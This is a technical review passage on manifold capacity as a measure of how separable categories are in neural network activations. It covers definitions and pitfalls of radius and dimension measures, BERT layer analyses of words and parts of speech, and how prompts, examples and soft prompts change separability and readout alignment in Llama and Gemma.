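The quantity b measures how hard the clouds would be to separate if their centres gave no help, and b − a is how much the centres reduce that difficulty. A small effective radius means that the centres reduce it a lot. Since a = b/(1 + (b − a)/a), replacing each quantity by its average leads back to α ≈ (1 + R⁻²)/D. In the 2018 theory, this formula was a limit for clouds with a large R√D. In GLUE, it is built into the definitions of radius and dimension, and the error comes from treating an average of ratios as a ratio of averages. Chou and colleagues report that the approximation works well empirically.

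The effective radius and dimension answer the objection that the 2018 measures treat each cloud as if its neighbours were random. Three further measures describe how the clouds lie relative to one another:

- Centre alignment is the average overlap between the centres of two clouds, the quantity that the 2018 theory left out when it assumed independent centres.
- Axis alignment is the average overlap between their axis parts, and it accounts for shared directions of variation.
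- Centre-axis alignment is the overlap between the centre of one cloud and the axis part of another. Its effect on capacity has no fixed direction.

The printed definitions of all three use the absolute values of inner products, which grow with the length of the vectors. The algorithm in the same paper divides by these lengths first, so its values are correlations, but it leaves out the absolute value. Positive and negative correlations can then cancel, and results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

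Chou and colleagues tested the measures on artificial data with known geometry, using two Gaussian clouds of 200 points each in 1,000 dimensions. When they varied the true dimension from 2 to 10 and the true radius from 0.8 to 2, the effective dimension and radius changed accordingly. They then fixed the dimension at 4 and the radius at 1 and raised the correlation between the centres from 0 to 0.8. Capacity fell, as expected, but at high correlations the effective radius also rose, even though the true radius had not changed. Raising the correlation between the axes instead increased capacity and, at high correlations, lowered the effective dimension.

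The five measures are therefore not independent causes of capacity. If the effective radius falls from one layer to the next, the clouds may have contracted, or their centres may have moved apart. The centre alignment can help distinguish these explanations. Effective measures can also differ from the intrinsic geometry of the clouds because they weight points by their importance for classification, according to a caption in *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*.

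### Other quantities with the same names

Kirsanov and colleagues use manifold capacity but replace the theory's radius and dimension with simpler quantities. Their reason is that the effective measures can take a complicated form when clouds are correlated and may not match the everyday idea of size or dimension. For the radius, they take the largest distance between any two points of the cloud. For the dimension, they take the participation ratio,

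PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λs are now the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, in other words the variances along its principal axes. If the variance is spread evenly over k axes, PR equals k. Kirsanov and colleagues describe it as roughly the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 to 90 per cent of the variance.

For a small ellipsoid with points spread evenly over its surface, PR and the manifold dimension are the same. They come apart for clouds with a few isolated extreme points. Consider a cloud of 200 points, two on each of 100 perpendicular axes, one on either side of the centre at a distance of 0.1. All axes have the same variance, so PR is 100. The manifold dimension is much lower. For almost every t, the anchor point is the end of a single axis, the one on which t has its largest component. D_M is therefore the average of the largest of 100 squared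 normal numbers, which is 7.7. (For large D, Chung and colleagues give the approximation 2 log D, which is 9.2 here.)

The difference has a large effect on the predicted capacity, which is 0.52 for a sphere with this radius and 100 dimensions but about 1.3 for the actual cloud. A plane that approaches the sphere from a random direction always meets a point 0.1 from the centre in that direction. The cloud of 200 points has nothing there, because most of its hull lies closer to the centre. Clouds in language-model studies have 50 or 100 samples in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they too have isolated corners. A high participation ratio therefore doesn't necessarily make them hard to separate.

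Unlike the manifold radius, the largest pairwise distance is an absolute length, and a single unusual sentence can determine it. If a layer doubles every activation, the largest distance doubles, but capacity and manifold radius stay the same. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream, so the overall length of the vectors can change from layer to layer without any change in separability.

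A third family of measures uses distances between nearest neighbours to estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the cloud locally. The result can be far from the other two measures, as Chung and colleagues' ring manifolds show. A ring is a closed curve, such as the responses to an object as it rotates through a full circle. One angle describes the position on the curve, so its nearest-neighbour dimension is 1. But the curve can wind through 20 dimensions with equal variance in each, which gives a participation ratio of 20. Its manifold dimension is around 6 when the ring is small and rises to 20 when it is large. Local dimension gives little information about capacity because a separating plane must have the whole curve on one side.

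The dimension and radius that Kirsanov and colleagues report therefore cannot be used in the formula (1 + R⁻²)/D. They can show that clouds became more compact or less varied as capacity rose, but not how much of the rise this accounts for. In some of the prompting experiments, the participation ratio fell whether capacity rose or fell, and Kirsanov and colleagues attributed the difference in capacity to how the clouds were arranged relative to one another.

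### A mean vector that all activations share

Activations in a transformer layer often share a large component, whatever the word or sentence. The theory's separating plane has to pass through the origin, and a manifold's radius is measured relative to its centre's distance from the origin, so this shared component affects both radius and centre correlation.

Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 3, a category-specific vector of length 1, and variation with a radius of 1 in 10 directions, all at right angles. Without the shared vector, the manifold radius is 1, the centre correlation is 0 and the capacity is 0.18. With it, each centre lies √10 ≈ 3.16 from the origin, so the manifold radius falls to 0.32. The correlation between any two centres rises to 0.9.

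The capacity is still about 0.18 if there are many categories with random signs, even though independent spheres with the new radius (R = 0.32) and D = 10 have a capacity of 0.58. The shared vector can only serve as a threshold, which barely helps when about half of the categories have each sign. The smaller radius and the higher centre correlation both come from the same shift, and their effects on capacity cancel. GLUE includes both effects, but the original formula for a single cloud among random others includes only the effect of the smaller radius.

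Centring removes the shared vector by subtracting the mean of all activations from every point. Subtracting each category's own mean would instead place all clouds on top of one another. In the example, centring brings the radius back to 1 and the centre correlation close to 0, but with 80 words it barely changes the capacity. If the shared vector grows from layer to layer, the uncentred radius falls even though the categories are no easier to separate, so comparing radii across layers is more informative after centring.

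With few categories, centring can change the capacity itself. Suppose two categories have each collapsed to a single point, and the points lie on opposite sides of the end of the shared vector, each at a distance of 1 from it. If the categories have opposite signs, the two signed points form an angle of 143 degrees. The critical dimension N* is then 1.30 and the capacity, 2/N*, is 1.54. After centring, the two signed points coincide, N* falls to 0.5 and the capacity rises to 4. If the categories have the same sign, centring has the opposite effect. Before centring, a plane through the origin can easily have both points on the same side. Afterwards, no such plane can, because the points lie on opposite sides of the origin.

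The effect is smaller for clouds that need many dimensions. A shared vector at right angles to everything else can raise N* by at most 1, which is 5 per cent if N* was 20. It can also lower N* when the labels are unbalanced, as when one sentiment is separated from four others, because the threshold then helps to separate them.

Of the simpler measures, the largest pairwise distance does not change, since the shared vector cancels in every difference. The participation ratio stays the same only if the calculation centres each cloud first. Kirsanov and colleagues write the covariance matrix as XXᵀ, which is correct up to a constant factor for centred data. Without centring, the mean acts as one very large axis. For example, a cloud with a total variance of 1 spread evenly over 50 axes has a participation ratio of 50, but if its mean has length 3 and is not subtracted, the same calculation gives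 1.2.

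## Word identity and part of speech across the layers of BERT-type models

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* used manifold radius, manifold dimension and centre correlation to explain how capacity changes across the layers of five transformers. All five are early transformers from 2018 and 2019, and the largest has 125 million parameters. No later study appears to have measured the capacity of words or parts of speech in a transformer, and the evidence for newer models is indirect.

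### Models and labels

BERT is the main subject of the study. Its training tasks were to recover hidden words and to predict whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but drops the second task and trains with larger batches. ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve layers, which cuts the number of parameters from 110 million to 11 million. DistilBERT has six layers and was trained to imitate BERT. The first GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, processes text only from left to right. All five models use vectors of 768 numbers.

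The 80 words are the most frequent in the Penn Treebank. Much of this corpus is financial news, so the list contains "billion", "stock" and "trading" as well as "the" and "of". The 33 part-of-speech tags come from the same corpus and are finer than the categories of school grammar, with separate tags for singular and plural nouns and for six verb forms. A second corpus supplies 61 semantic tags, which mark aspects of meaning such as comparison or implication. The named-entity labels divide names and values into 18 kinds, such as persons, organisations and dates, and distinguish the first word of a name from the words after it. With one more label for all other words, there are 37 in total. Dependency depth is the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence's grammatical tree, and ranges from 0 to 21.

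The study calculated the four measures at every layer, using 50 occurrences per label, and averaged them over five repetitions. Most of its graphs show each value divided by the value in the first layer. They therefore show how much separability changed, and two kinds of label with the same curve can have very different capacities.

### Masked and unmasked words

The study ran sentences through the BERT-type models under two conditions. In the unmasked condition, the sentence stays intact and the vector comes from the word's own position. In the masked condition, a placeholder replaces the word, and the vector at the placeholder gets the label of the word the model should predict. GPT's training doesn't use a placeholder, so this condition suits only the other four models.

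When "back" is masked in "he paid back the loan", attention adds information from "paid" and "loan" to the vector at that position, and the vector moves towards the vectors from other sentences where "back" would fit. Across BERT's layers, the capacity for masked words rises, while the manifolds' radius, dimension and centre correlation fall.

BERT's training on masked text rewards only recovering words, but relative to the first layer, the capacities for parts of speech, semantic tags and named entities rise about as much as the capacity for words. The 2020 study suggests that BERT uses this category information to predict the word. The measurements would look the same if the categories became separable only as a by-product of the words becoming separable. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that removes part-of-speech information from the vectors.

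In the unmasked condition, a word such as "market" starts as a compact cloud well apart from the others, so word capacity is highest in the embedding layer. Each layer then adds information from a different sentence to each of the fifty vectors, and word capacity falls steeply while the radius, dimension and centre correlation rise. (One sentence in the supplement gives the masked and unmasked directions for words the wrong way round. The explanation after it agrees with the main text.)

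Part-of-speech capacity also falls on unmasked data, but less than word capacity, because two effects oppose each other. A word's embedding already contains information about its usual tag, which fades along with the word's identity. Meanwhile, context adds information about how the word is used in the sentence. Semantic tags behave similarly. Guessing each word's most frequent semantic tag is right 77 per cent of the time, and capacity drops by 0.06 for these tags and 0.6 for words, according to the supplement. For named entities, the two effects roughly cancel, and capacity hardly changes as the radius falls and the dimension and centre correlation rise.

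| Kind of label | Number of labels | Capacity with depth, masked | Capacity with depth, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 80 | rises | falls steeply |
| Part of speech | 33 | rises | falls less |
| Semantic tag | 61 | rises | falls slightly |
| Named entity | up to 37 | rises | almost constant |
| Dependency depth | 22 | falls | almost constant |

These results are for BERT, and the other models showed similar trends. In all of them, capacity fell quickly for unmasked words and more gradually for grammatical and semantic categories.

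Although capacity rises only on masked data, it is higher overall on unmasked data. One likely reason is that several words often fit the same gap. Both "off" and "back" fit "He paid … the loan", so the masked clouds for these two words overlap no matter how well a model predicts the missing word.

A table in the supplement allows an absolute estimate of how far the capacity for parts of speech falls without masking. The table covers fine-tuning BERT on tagging, but its first row comes after a single update, which can hardly have changed the model. In that row, the capacity for the 33 tags is 0.0903, which is 61 per cent of its value in the embedding layer, so the embedding value is about 0.148. The table does not name the layer measured, but it is presumably the last, since the tagger takes its input from there. The number of dimensions needed to separate the tags therefore grows from about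 223 in the embedding layer to 365 in the last layer.

Support vector machines trained to separate each part of speech from the rest gave similar results. The measure was the distance of that tag's vectors from the boundary, divided by the distance between the two groups' centres. With depth, the typical value grew on masked data and shrank towards zero on unmasked data. The agreement is weaker without the division, because the peak of the masked distribution then moves towards the wrong side of the boundary and only the upper tail moves outwards. Whether the classifier's accuracy on unmasked data rises or falls with depth depends on the number of training examples.

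### Shuffled labels and untrained weights

Capacity for shuffled labels stayed close to the unstructured baseline in both conditions, so BERT's layers do not make arbitrary groupings of vectors easier to separate.

In a BERT with random weights, including random embeddings, capacity on unmasked data started above the baseline, because even a random embedding gives every occurrence of a word the same vector. It then stayed at about that level. On masked data, capacity fell with depth, so the rise in the trained model is a result of training. Training probably also causes the steep fall in unmasked word capacity, since random attention weights also mix in context but barely change capacity.

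### Words with several parts of speech

The 2020 study used its 25 ambiguous words to isolate what context contributes. Each word occurs with at least three part-of-speech tags, and four of them ("back", "cut", "set" and "close") have four. Some distinctions are familiar, such as "face" as a noun or a verb, while others are finer, such as "closed" as a past tense, a past participle or an adjective. For 14 of the 25 words, at least two of the tags are forms of the verb.

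The study first plotted the vectors along the directions in which they vary most. In the first layer, each word forms its own cluster, in which its different uses nearly overlap. In later layers, the clusters expand as the uses move apart.

Such movement within each word does not guarantee that the tags are separable across words. A readout for nouns has to put the noun uses of "face", "show" and "back" on the same side, which is difficult if each word's noun uses have moved in a different direction. The study therefore pooled the occurrences of all 25 words by tag and measured the capacity of the pooled clouds. Capacity rose with depth, while the radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. For occurrences sampled at random from the whole corpus, capacity fell with depth. BERT thus makes parts of speech more separable when the word itself gives little information about its tag.

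The effect is strongest in the middle layers. The study suggests that predicting a word in BERT's last layer may bring different uses of the same word closer together again.

Both curves are relative to the first layer, so they do not show that the tags of ambiguous words ever become more separable than those of ordinary words. The tags of ambiguous words start out less separable because the words' different uses nearly coincide at the input. The list also covers only 13 of the 33 tags, and two of them, determiner and predeterminer, come from one word, "half".

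### Open and closed word classes

Closed classes, such as determiners, prepositions and pronouns, contain few words and seldom gain new ones, while open classes, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, contain many. The supplement lists 17 tags in each group, but foreign words appear in both lists, so there are 33 distinct tags. Cardinal numbers count as a closed class, even though a text can contain any number of different ones.

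Some closed-class tags cover a single word. The Penn tag for "to" is one of these, so its 50 samples form a word manifold. In BERT, closed-class tags behave much like words. They start out well separated, their radius and dimension grow with depth, and their capacity falls considerably. Open-class tags are entangled from the start and change little.

The baseline for unstructured points helps explain why the two groups start so far apart. Suppose the embeddings of different words pointed in independent random directions and position made no difference. A tag whose samples include k different words would then be a cloud of k distinct points, with a capacity of about 2/k. This is 2 for "to", 0.2 for a tag with ten words and 0.04 for a sample of fifty different nouns. Real noun embeddings share features, so their capacity should be higher than this, but a tag that covers more words is still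 likely to have a lower capacity at the input.

The study compared the number of different words in each part-of-speech or semantic tag with the relative change in the tag's capacity, radius and dimension from the first layer to the last. Tags with more words had a more favourable change in capacity and less growth in radius and dimension. The study concludes that context counteracts the expansion of the word clouds most strongly in these tags. Part of this correlation could be a floor effect, because a capacity that starts near 0.04 can't fall much further.

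The closed classes could account for the whole decline in part-of-speech capacity. If half of the tags had a capacity of 1 in the embedding layer and 0.1 in the last, while the other half stayed at 0.08, the overall capacity, a harmonic mean, would fall from 0.148 to 0.089. The individual values are invented, but these overall capacities are almost the same as the estimates for BERT.

### Training BERT to tag parts of speech

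Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a new task. The 2020 study fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech and measured capacity on unmasked data after 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 updates. It also recorded the tagger's F1 score, which combines the fraction of assigned tags that are correct with the fraction of true tags the model finds. A perfect tagger has an F1 score of 1.

| Updates | Capacity | Dimensions needed for 33 tags | F1 |
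|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0903 | 365 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.0915 | 361 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0998 | 331 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.1362 | 242 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.2361 | 140 | 0.87 |

After 50 updates, the tags occupied fewer than half as many dimensions as at the start. The trend across layers also reversed. The tags became easier to separate with depth, as capacity rose to 1.63 times its value in the embedding layer.

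The study reports a correlation of 0.93 between capacity and F1 as a sign that capacity captures task performance. Five checkpoints from one training run are weak evidence for this, because both quantities rise with training time. The number of updates correlates at 0.99 with capacity and 0.96 with F1, so any quantity that grew steadily over the run would also have correlated strongly with F1. Comparing different models after the same amount of training would be a better test.

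F1 and capacity also changed by different amounts across the early checkpoints. Between the first and the tenth update, F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.34, while capacity rose by only a tenth and was already well above the unstructured baseline after the first update. A new tagger's output layer starts with random weights, so its first scores are low even if the tags are already separable.

Training on tags also increased the capacities for words, named entities, semantic tags and dependency depth on unmasked data. On masked data, part-of-speech capacity barely changed and the capacities for most other labels rose slightly, but words and named entities became less separable. The fine-tuning sentences contain no placeholders, so this training never acts directly on the vectors at masked positions.

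### Dependency depth and a capacity for quantities

Dependency depth was the only kind of label whose capacity fell on masked data. Its radius and centre correlation also fell, which should have raised capacity, but its dimension rose. On unmasked data, the capacity, radius and dimension hardly changed, and the centre correlation peaked in the middle layers. The study attributes this to depth being an ordered quantity, while capacity treats the 22 depths as unrelated categories.

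Capacity is poorly suited to an ordered label such as depth, as an idealised case shows. Suppose a layer encoded depth perfectly, with all words of the same depth at one point and the 22 points in order along a line. A flat boundary can cut this line only once, so it can produce only 44 of the 4,194,304 dichotomies. Adding dimensions would not help, because the points would still lie on a line. The layer would have a very low capacity, even though a single weighted sum could return the exact depth of every word. According to the study, a high centre correlation between depths in a real layer may reflect this kind of order.

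Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, developed a capacity for labels of this kind. They divide a quantity into P levels and treat the activations at each level as a manifold with a number y as its label. A readout with weight vector w has to satisfy

|w · x − y| ≤ ε for every point x of every manifold

where ε is the permitted error. With depths as labels, an ε just below 0.5 would mean that rounding the output always gives the right depth. Regression capacity is again P divided by the critical dimension, except that the readout has to stay within the permitted error instead of separating a dichotomy.

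For single points in random directions with random labels and no permitted error, the regression capacity is 1, half the classification capacity of 2. N dimensions can exactly match at most N arbitrary numbers. Capacity rises with the permitted error and falls as the manifolds' radius or dimension grows. The ordered line from the example would have a high regression capacity because it needs only one or two dimensions.

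Slatton and colleagues checked their formulas on artificial manifolds and then applied the measure to recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The animals viewed objects of varying size and position against changing backgrounds. For each property, the analysis used five levels with 15 images each. Regression capacity increased from the pixels to area V4 and again to the inferior temporal cortex, in line with earlier results from trained decoders. No one appears to have applied the measure to a language model, so it is unknown whether regression capacity for dependency depth increases across BERT's layers.

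### Evidence from newer models

No study appears to have repeated the word and part-of-speech measurements on a newer decoder (a left-to-right model such as Llama or Gemma). In February 2026, Chun and colleagues still called the use of manifold capacity on large language models "nascent". Their overview describes the 2020 study as an analysis of static word embeddings, although most of the vectors in that study come from the contextual layers above the embedding. Several recent papers address related questions with other methods.

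Probes show a similar decline for word identity. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on 25 models, including BERT, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some probes predicted a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth in every group of models. It fell most in BERT and the related DeBERTa, so BERT may be an extreme case. Decoders with more than five billion parameters retained more accuracy in their deeper layers. The decline may also be less regular in large models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes for the input token did very well in the earliest layers and worse at mid-depth, then partly recovered before declining again near the end.

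Grammatical categories stay more predictable across layers. A second set of probes by Li and Subramani predicted inflection, such as plural or past tense, and scored between about 0.9 and 1.0 in English at every depth. The Penn tags encode many of the same distinctions. Li and Subramani caution that part of the contrast may reflect task difficulty, since there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each part of speech and found stable scores across layers, with a slight dip in the last few. Neither result reproduces the fall in unmasked part-of-speech capacity in BERT, but neither contradicts it, because a near-perfect probe score cannot show how many dimensions the categories need.

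Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, came close to repeating the experiment on ambiguous words. They selected 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and ran them through six decoders with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each word in each of its two uses, they averaged the vectors and split the average into four parts:

average = overall mean + word part + class part + interaction

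The word part is common to both uses of "walk", the class part is common to all verbs or all nouns, and the interaction is specific to "walk" as a verb. The class part and the interaction both grow with depth. At the input, the interaction makes up less than 1 per cent of the variation in these averages. In the deepest layer, it makes up 10 to 24 per cent, and the class part makes up 4 to 8 per cent. After Houghton and colleagues removed the word part and the direction common to all verbs, a probe in the larger of their Pythia models could still distinguish the noun and verb uses of a single word with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

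Much of the difference between a word's noun and verb uses is therefore specific to that word, at least in these decoders. If the same is true of BERT, it would help explain how each word's uses can move apart while the parts of speech as a whole become harder to separate. A single readout for all words benefits most from the part of this difference that words share, which is small.

The available comparison of open and closed classes uses intrinsic dimension, estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, measured it for eight parts of speech in two encoders, which read in both directions, and two decoders, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The dimension of closed classes rose earlier and fell sooner than that of open classes. In Gemma, for example, determiners, pronouns and adpositions peaked at layer 6 and again at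 layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peaked later. The differences between categories narrowed towards the last layers. In BERT, by contrast, the manifold dimension of closed classes increased with depth. The two results are hard to compare because local dimension is a weak guide to whether a flat boundary can separate whole categories. In the two encoders, however, linear classifiers for grammatical role did best in the layers with the lowest intrinsic dimension. This is a correlation across layers, and Vallisa and colleagues did not test for it in the decoders.

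## In-context classification: instructions, examples and trained prompts

A large language model can sort the same sentence by sentiment, topic or intent, depending on the prompt that precedes it, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Kirsanov and colleagues measured whether a prompt makes a task's categories easier to separate in the model's activations. They compared written instructions, labelled examples, and "soft" prompts made of trained vectors.

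### Sentences and prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They also ran the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. They used the base versions of both models, which have had no extra training in following instructions.

They found no existing dataset with enough labels per sentence, so they had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write one. Each sentence has a sentiment (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), a topic (such as health or sports) and an intent (such as literal or sarcastic). For example, "Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle" is labeled fear, health and literal. In each request, they fixed two of the labels and asked Claude for two sentences for each of the five values of the third, so the three sets of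 labels should be nearly independent. The dataset has 500 training sentences and 500 test sentences, with 100 test sentences per category in every task. As a check on the synthetic data, they repeated the single-task experiments on AG News, which sorts news items into four sections, and TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they need.

The control prompt contains only the word "Text:", the test sentence and the word "Category:". The instruction prompt adds a statement that this is a classification task and a list of the five category names. The example prompt instead adds 1 to 40 labelled sentences in the same layout, spread as evenly as possible across the categories. The labels are the true category names, letter codes, or category names shuffled so that, for example, every joyful sentence is labelled "Anger".

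The study recorded activations at two sites. The sentence vector is the residual stream averaged over the tokens of the test sentence. The instruction or examples can affect it because they come before the sentence. The last-token vector is the residual stream at the colon after "Category", from which the model predicts its answer. Information about the sentence can reach the colon only through attention.

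Instructions led to higher accuracy than five or fewer examples. With more than five, the examples did better, and accuracy soon levelled off. Short example prompts may do worse partly because they omit some category names. The instruction lists all five, but a prompt with two examples shows at most two, so the model must produce the others without having seen them in the prompt. Letter codes required more examples than true names. With shuffled names, accuracy stayed low whether Kirsanov and colleagues scored the answers against the shuffled or the original labels.

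### Capacity at the sentence tokens

Examples raised the capacity of the sentence vectors in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12. Instructions had little effect there. As capacity rose, the clouds' dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell and the correlations between the clouds became more favourable.

Examples labelled with true names, letter codes or shuffled names led to surprisingly similar geometry, so the increase in capacity must come mainly from the example sentences and not from their pairing with labels. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that including samples from the same input distribution in the prompt improves the sentence vectors. However, they report no control with unrelated text of the same length or with examples from another dataset, so some of the effect could come from the longer context or the repeated layout.

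### Capacity at the last token

At the last token, instructions increased capacity relative to the control prompt from around layer 8 through the final layer. The increase came mostly from a lower dimension, together with changes in the correlations between clouds. Examples increased capacity further, even when there were so few that accuracy was lower than with instructions.

Labels matter more at this site. Letter codes led to much lower capacity than true names, which fits their lower accuracy. Shuffled names led to about the same capacity as true names, even though their accuracy was much lower.

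Capacity depends only on which sentences belong to the same cloud. Renaming joy as "Anger" leaves every cloud unchanged, so capacity is the same for the original and shuffled tasks. The high capacity shows that joyful sentences are still easy to separate from angry ones, but it doesn't measure whether the model has learned anything about the new names.

### Examples of a different task

Because every sentence has a label for each of three tasks, Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt the model for one task and measure capacity for another. This gives nine combinations of prompt and labels, six of which pair a prompt with another task's labels. For each set of labels, they divided the capacity by its value under the control prompt.

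In the sentence vectors, examples of one task also raised capacity for the other two. For instance, examples of topic classification made sentiments easier to separate. The increase was smaller than with matching examples but occurred in the same layers. Dimension fell in both cases, which explains the general rise but does not fully explain why matching examples helped more. The study attributes the difference to how the clouds are positioned relative to one another.

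At the last token, adding more mismatched examples raised capacity for the other tasks in earlier layers and lowered it in later layers. Matching examples raised capacity from about layer 12 to the final layer. This makes sense because keeping the topics separate no longer helps if the next word should be a sentiment.

Dimension cannot explain the reversal, since it fell for both matching and mismatched tasks as examples were added. The correlation between the clouds' axes of variation and their centres did follow capacity. The study's correlation measures do not include the correlation between different centres, so the results do not show whether the centres moved closer together.

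### Trained soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that the model receives before the embedded sentence. Unlike the embeddings of an ordinary prompt, these vectors need not correspond to any words. Kirsanov and colleagues trained soft prompts of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 vectors on the 500 training sentences, leaving the model unchanged. Every vector started as a copy of the embedding of "Category", and gradient descent adjusted it to make the correct category name more likely. A five-vector prompt for Llama has 20,480 adjustable numbers.

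Soft prompts were more accurate than examples, and their length made no significant difference. But the comparison favours soft prompts, because training used all 500 labelled sentences, while the longest example prompt contained 40.

Soft prompts changed capacity mainly in the late layers. For the sentence vectors, capacity lacked the peak around layer 12 that examples had produced, and in later layers a soft prompt for one task lowered capacity for the others. At the last token, capacity for the trained task began to rise at a later layer than with instructions or examples, and it reached a level between the two, above instructions and below examples. Capacity for the other tasks fell sharply, more than with examples. Again, the dimension and radius of individual clouds could not explain the difference between tasks, and the study attributes it to how the clouds are aligned relative to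 one another.

| Prompt | Capacity of sentence vectors | Capacity of last-token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, same task | changes little | rises from about layer 8 |
| Examples, same task | rises in early and middle layers | rises further, up to the final layer |
| Examples, different task | rises less, in the same layers | rises in earlier layers, falls in later ones |
| Soft prompt, same task | changes mainly in late layers | rises in late layers, but less than with examples |
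| Soft prompt, different task | falls in late layers | falls sharply in late layers |

The most accurate prompts therefore did not produce the highest capacity. Training optimized the soft prompts to make the model output the right word, which requires more than separable categories.

### Readout alignment

The model's output layer gives each token v in the vocabulary a score, called a logit:

logit of v = u_v · h

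Here h is the last token's final vector and u_v is a fixed vector for token v. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token. Readout alignment measures how well these fixed vectors line up with the directions that separate the categories. Capacity allows for any linear readout, but the model has only the one given by these fixed vectors.

Accuracy can collapse while the categories stay separate. Suppose, for example, that h has only two coordinates. "Joy" has the logit h₁, "Anger" has −h₁ and a line break has h₂. Joyful sentences lie near (1, 0) and angry ones near (−1, 0), so the model answers correctly. Now suppose a different set of examples adds 2 to the second coordinate of every vector. The clouds move to (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the line break has the highest logit for every sentence, and accuracy drops to zero. If the examples instead add 2 to the first coordinate,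 the clouds move to (3, 0) and (1, 0). The model always answers "Joy" and is right half the time. In both cases, the clouds keep their shape and their distance from each other.

Kirsanov and colleagues found a similar contrast when they repeated the experiment with different random sets of examples. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, while capacity at the final layer hardly changed. The five worst runs had nearly the same capacity across the layers as the five best, and even the worst runs had a clearly higher capacity than the instruction prompt. They conclude that few-shot prompting is unstable mainly because of poor readout alignment.

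If all test sentences in a run follow the same examples, a shared shift like the one in the small example could produce this result. Capacity responds only weakly to a shift that all activations share, at least when the clouds span many dimensions. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied shared shifts caused by instructions. They gave OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B the same texts with different questions, for example about a story's topic or its emotion. On average, a shift common to all texts explained more of the change in the last-token vectors than any of the more complex transformations added to it. Applying only this shift at one layer substantially changed the models' answers, but reproducing the new arrangement of the categories required a more general linear map. The experiments did not cover labelled examples, so it is still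 an open question whether different sets of examples mainly cause shared shifts.

The output layer is the same in every run, so poor alignment means that the earlier layers have placed the clouds where the output layer predicts the wrong labels for them. With shuffled names, for instance, the earlier layers would have to move the joyful sentences to where the output layer predicts "Anger" to get the right answer.

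### Answers in the wrong format

The accuracy scores in the prompting study depend on both telling the categories apart and answering with a category name. An answer counted as correct only if the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary was the first token of the right label, so a model that recognised joy but answered "Happiness" would have been marked wrong.

The lowest scores suggest that format played a large part. The test set is balanced, so always answering "Joy" would give an accuracy of 0.2. If the model does at least this well whenever it gives one of the five names, an accuracy below 0.1 means that it gives one of them less than half the time. It could instead be systematically confusing the categories, but that seems unlikely with true labels. The low scores also cannot be due to a name missing from the prompt, because a prompt with five examples includes each category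 once.

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) provides more direct evidence that examples teach models which answers to give. It divides the improvement from examples into three factors, which are using the right set of labels, using the right format, and discriminating better between inputs. Label set and format accounted for much of the improvement, while discrimination made the least stable contribution. On AG News and TREC, the two public datasets in the prompting study, the label set mattered more than the other two factors combined.

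Answering in the wrong format is still a form of poor readout alignment, because the output layer gives an irrelevant token the highest score. Restricting the answer to the five names solves the problem if the model separates joy from anger along the right direction and only a line break outscores the correct name. It does not help if the separating direction is wrong.

Format is a weaker explanation for the low accuracy with shuffled names, at least when the prompt has many examples. The model does well with the same words and layout when the labels are true, so it has enough information to choose an allowed answer. The low accuracy more likely comes from the unusual pairing of names and sentences.

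### Comparing the model's answers with an independent readout

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, proved a result that makes the distinction precise. For a task with labels A and B, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that of the best linear readout. To get a sentence with label A right, the model must give A a higher logit than B, so that

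(u_A − u_B) · h > 0

This comparison is itself a linear readout. The model reaches the best possible accuracy if one of the two labels scores higher than every other token for every sentence and u_A − u_B points in the direction of best separation. The model outputs a token that is neither label when the first condition fails, and it can confuse the two labels when the second fails.

Yang and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy can fall sharply while the categories remain separable in its hidden states. They switched off the induction heads, the attention heads that most strongly copy labels from earlier examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy fell from 81 to 2.5 per cent, but a classifier trained on the hidden states could still separate the categories about as well as before. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The datasets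 have two to six labels, so guessing among the labels would have scored at least 17 per cent. With the induction heads off, the model must have answered mostly with other tokens.

An earlier paper, *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024), tested the second condition without the complication of format by allowing models to choose only among the label words. It compared their answers with those of a simple separate classifier, which averages the final hidden states of 16 labelled prompts per category and assigns a new prompt to the nearest average. The classifier's boundary between any two categories is a hyperplane. Across ten datasets and six models, including Llama 3 8B, it scored about 20 per cent higher than the best alternative based on the models' output probabilities, and its improvement over the models' unadjusted answers reached about 100 per cent.

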